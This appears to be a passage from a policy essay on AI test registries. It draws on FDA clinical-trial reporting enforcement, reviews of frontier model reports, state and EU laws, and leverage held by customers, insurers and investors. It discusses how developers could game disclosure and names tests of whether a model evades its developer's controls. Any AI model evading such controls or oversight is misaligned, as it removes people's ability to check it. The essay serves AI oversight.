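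Reporting has improved since then. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* says that 15,095 of 19,429 trials (77.7%) had reported results as of October 2023, citing a website that DeVito and colleagues set up to track the law. That figure probably includes late results, so it should be compared with the earlier 63.8%. In 2026 the FDA did its own count and found that 29.6% of the trials likely to be covered had posted no results, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The FDA may have counted different trials, so the two figures don't show that reporting got worse after 2023.

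The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* says the website assumes a fine of $11,569 a day, starting 30 days after the deadline. A sponsor that is a year late could therefore owe about $3.9 million for a single trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no sign that it had collected any.

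The FDA apparently still hasn't fined anyone. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and can follow it with a public notice of noncompliance. It sent the first public notice in 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight notices, none with a fine. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more letters went out in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

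Campaigners have petitioned the FDA to impose the fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes how the agency agreed to make its pre-notices public but refused to commit to penalties, citing its discretion. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* quotes the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, complaining that companies suppress unfavourable results "far too often".

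If the FDA fined one in every 300 late sponsors $3.9 million, a sponsor could expect being late to cost $13,000 on average. Even that estimate is too high, because the FDA has issued only about ten public notices in five years, none of which is known to have led to a fine. There were more than 3,000 late trials in 2026 alone.

Individual warnings do seem to work, however. Ramachandran and colleagues found that after 57 pre-notices, the missing information arrived in a median of 22 days, according to RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*. TechTarget reports that Ocugen, which had not posted a failed trial of a dry-eye drug, did so within 30 days of receiving a public notice. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond less quickly, but letters cost so little that the agency could easily send more and find out.

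Pressure from campaigners seems to be weaker. The student-founded group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines used the tracking website to press 39 sponsors with poor records. The group's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, and some sponsors became less compliant.

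An AI registry could copy some of the law's details. If a sponsor doesn't enter the date a trial finished, the deadline runs from the date the sponsor predicted, so it can't avoid the deadline by leaving the field blank. The sponsor is also responsible for errors in its own entry. But ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't show which trials the law covers, although it has that information, so outsiders have to infer it from other fields. An AI registry should publicly mark every test that has a deadline and show how much time is left.

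Sponsors have also found that they can submit results on time and then cancel the submission before the registry has finished checking it. The tracking website lists these cases separately. A developer could similarly meet a deadline with a placeholder report, so a test should count as reported only when the planned scores are public.

The main lesson is to leave the enforcer less discretion. For an AI test, the registry could mark a report as missing the day after the deadline, send a public warning a week later, and apply a modest penalty automatically after 30 days. A $50,000 fine imposed every time would probably get more reports published than a $3.9 million fine that is never imposed.

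### What published AI reports let outsiders check

AI has no comparable registry, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the reports that developers publish with their models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared each chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM* reporting standard. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers had led the writing of *STREAM*.

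For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers scored the report separately and then settled disagreements with the third. The researchers also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but no report came close to that total on a single benchmark. On their best-documented benchmarks, the o3 and Claude reports each met 11 criteria at least in part, while Google's report never met more than five.

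Outsiders can check some things with these documents. The Gemini report compared the new model only with older Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached the level of a human expert. Reed and colleagues looked up human experts' scores on the same six tests and found that Gemini beat them on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

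The o3 report shows how much the choice of measure matters. On a test of practical virology, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version itself, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated in its report which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out, so this isn't evidence of outcome switching. The problem could be discovered only because an outsider had the questions and access to both models.

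No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that statement, an outsider can't tell whether the developer judged its model by a standard it set in advance or one it chose after seeing the scores.

Three reports from one spring are a small and now rather old sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But even a report that met every criterion would not make the reconciliation possible, because it would describe only the tests it contains, and the reader would not know whether the developer had run 12 tests or 20.

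### What the laws require

Several laws now oblige developers to test their models or to describe their tests, but the public mostly gets summaries.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and regulators can fine those that don't. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they send detailed results to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on each model. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The code also requires developers to use independent evaluators, but it allows exceptions, for instance if a developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

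California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. The developer sends summaries about models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows SB 53.

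The yearly outside audit under Illinois' SB 315, described earlier, need not produce new test scores. Two California bills from 2025 also focused on auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public list of AI auditors. Neither bill would have made test scores public.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

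Neither the European nor the Californian rules require developers to register their test plans publicly in advance. But California's SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each failure to follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to register its tests and publish every planned score within 60 days, the attorney general could enforce that promise. In Illinois, an auditor could check each year whether the developer had kept the same promise.

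The developer can still remove the promise from its framework. California requires it to publish a material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore see a bad score, change the framework and withhold the result. To prevent this, the promise should state that any change applies only to tests registered afterwards.

### Who else has leverage

Legislators can bind every developer at once, but they are not the only people with something that developers want.

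| Who | What they could demand | Who would see the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Named tests and a deadline for publishing the scores | The public, if the law says so | The regulator may never impose a penalty |
| Customers | Lower payments while a report is overdue | The public, if the contract says so | They care most about harm to themselves |
| Insurers | Registered tests as a condition of cover | Usually only the insurer | A rich developer can do without cover |
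| Investors | A full list of tests before they put in money | Usually only the investors | Bad news reduces the value of their own shares |
| Government test bodies | A public plan before each test | The body, and the public if it publishes | Developers can usually refuse to take part |

Customers have the most immediate power, but their interests differ from the public's. A bank wants to know whether a model will make mistakes with its accounts. It has less reason to care whether the model can help a stranger attack a hospital, and may even prefer a more capable model. Government departments are an exception, because they would also have to deal with an attack on a hospital. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence.

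A purchasing contract could reduce the customer's monthly payment by 2% for every registered test whose report is more than 14 days late. On a contract worth $20 million a year, four overdue reports would cost the developer about $133,000 a month. This is a small amount for a frontier developer, but the total would grow if other customers adopted the same clause. The deduction is also easier to apply than a ban on using the model, which officials would be tempted to waive because it would disrupt the customer's own work.

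Insurers have a stronger reason to care about harm to third parties, because they may have to pay for it. However, they can price a policy using confidential results and gain little from publishing them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for those risks. This requirement would make it harder for a developer to go without insurance. An insurer could then insist that the developer publish its results as well as share them privately.

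Investors are least reliable as enforcers of the commitment after they have invested. Before a funding round, they want to hear about a worrying score, such as a 63, because it may mean delays and expensive safeguards. Once they own part of the company, they lose money if the score becomes public. They could usefully demand the commitment as a condition of investing.

The British and American government institutes could act on their own by publishing a list of the tests they begin and the date each report is due. They might fear losing the access that developers voluntarily give them. However, the list would reveal very little, and a developer that objected to it would have to explain why.

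Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The same body could keep the registry, so customers and insurers wouldn't each have to judge whether a developer's tests are good.

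### If developers test less or refuse access

A developer under pressure to publish may stop running tests that could embarrass it, as the theory of disclosure predicts. The reconciliation method would reward this. In the example, four of the 20 tests had no report, so the share of reassuring results could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If developers had never registered those four tests, the checker would see a perfect record of 16 reports for 16 tests, with 75% of the results reassuring.

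A developer could also improve its record by adding easy tests. Suppose developers register 20 more tests that no model could fail and publish all the results. The share of published reports that are reassuring rises from 75% to 89%, and the range moves up to between 80% and 90%, although nobody has learned anything new about the dangerous abilities.

A list of expected tests solves both problems. Legislators, large customers or the accrediting body could decide that every frontier model needs, for example, one test of hacking, one of biological weapons and one of whether it evades its developer's controls. If nobody registered a test on the list, the checker would count it as missing. The checker would leave out tests that aren't on the list or report them separately. If the four dropped tests were on the list, the range would return to 60% to 80%.

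The list of compulsory tests has to change as new dangers appear, and a developer may know about a danger before anyone else does. Developers will also do the minimum on tests they dislike, for example by cutting elicitation from ten days to one. Each compulsory test therefore needs a required minimum level of elicitation.

Outside evaluators can make refusals visible by publishing their requests. The record might show that an evaluator asked on 3 March to run the hacking test, and that the developer declined on 20 March because it thought the exercises were unsafe. Some refusals are reasonable, since a developer may receive dozens of requests, including some from people who could not run a serious test. Only requests from accredited evaluators should count, and the developer's reason should appear beside the refusal.

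A developer that refuses every evaluator will lose little unless refusing has consequences. Customers can treat a refusal like an overdue report and reduce their payments. An insurer can assume that an untested model would have scored 100 on the hacking exercises and charge accordingly, which gives any developer whose model would score lower a reason to let the evaluator in. A government can forbid the release, but it can't easily stop the developer from using the model internally, so the duty to test has to begin with internal use.
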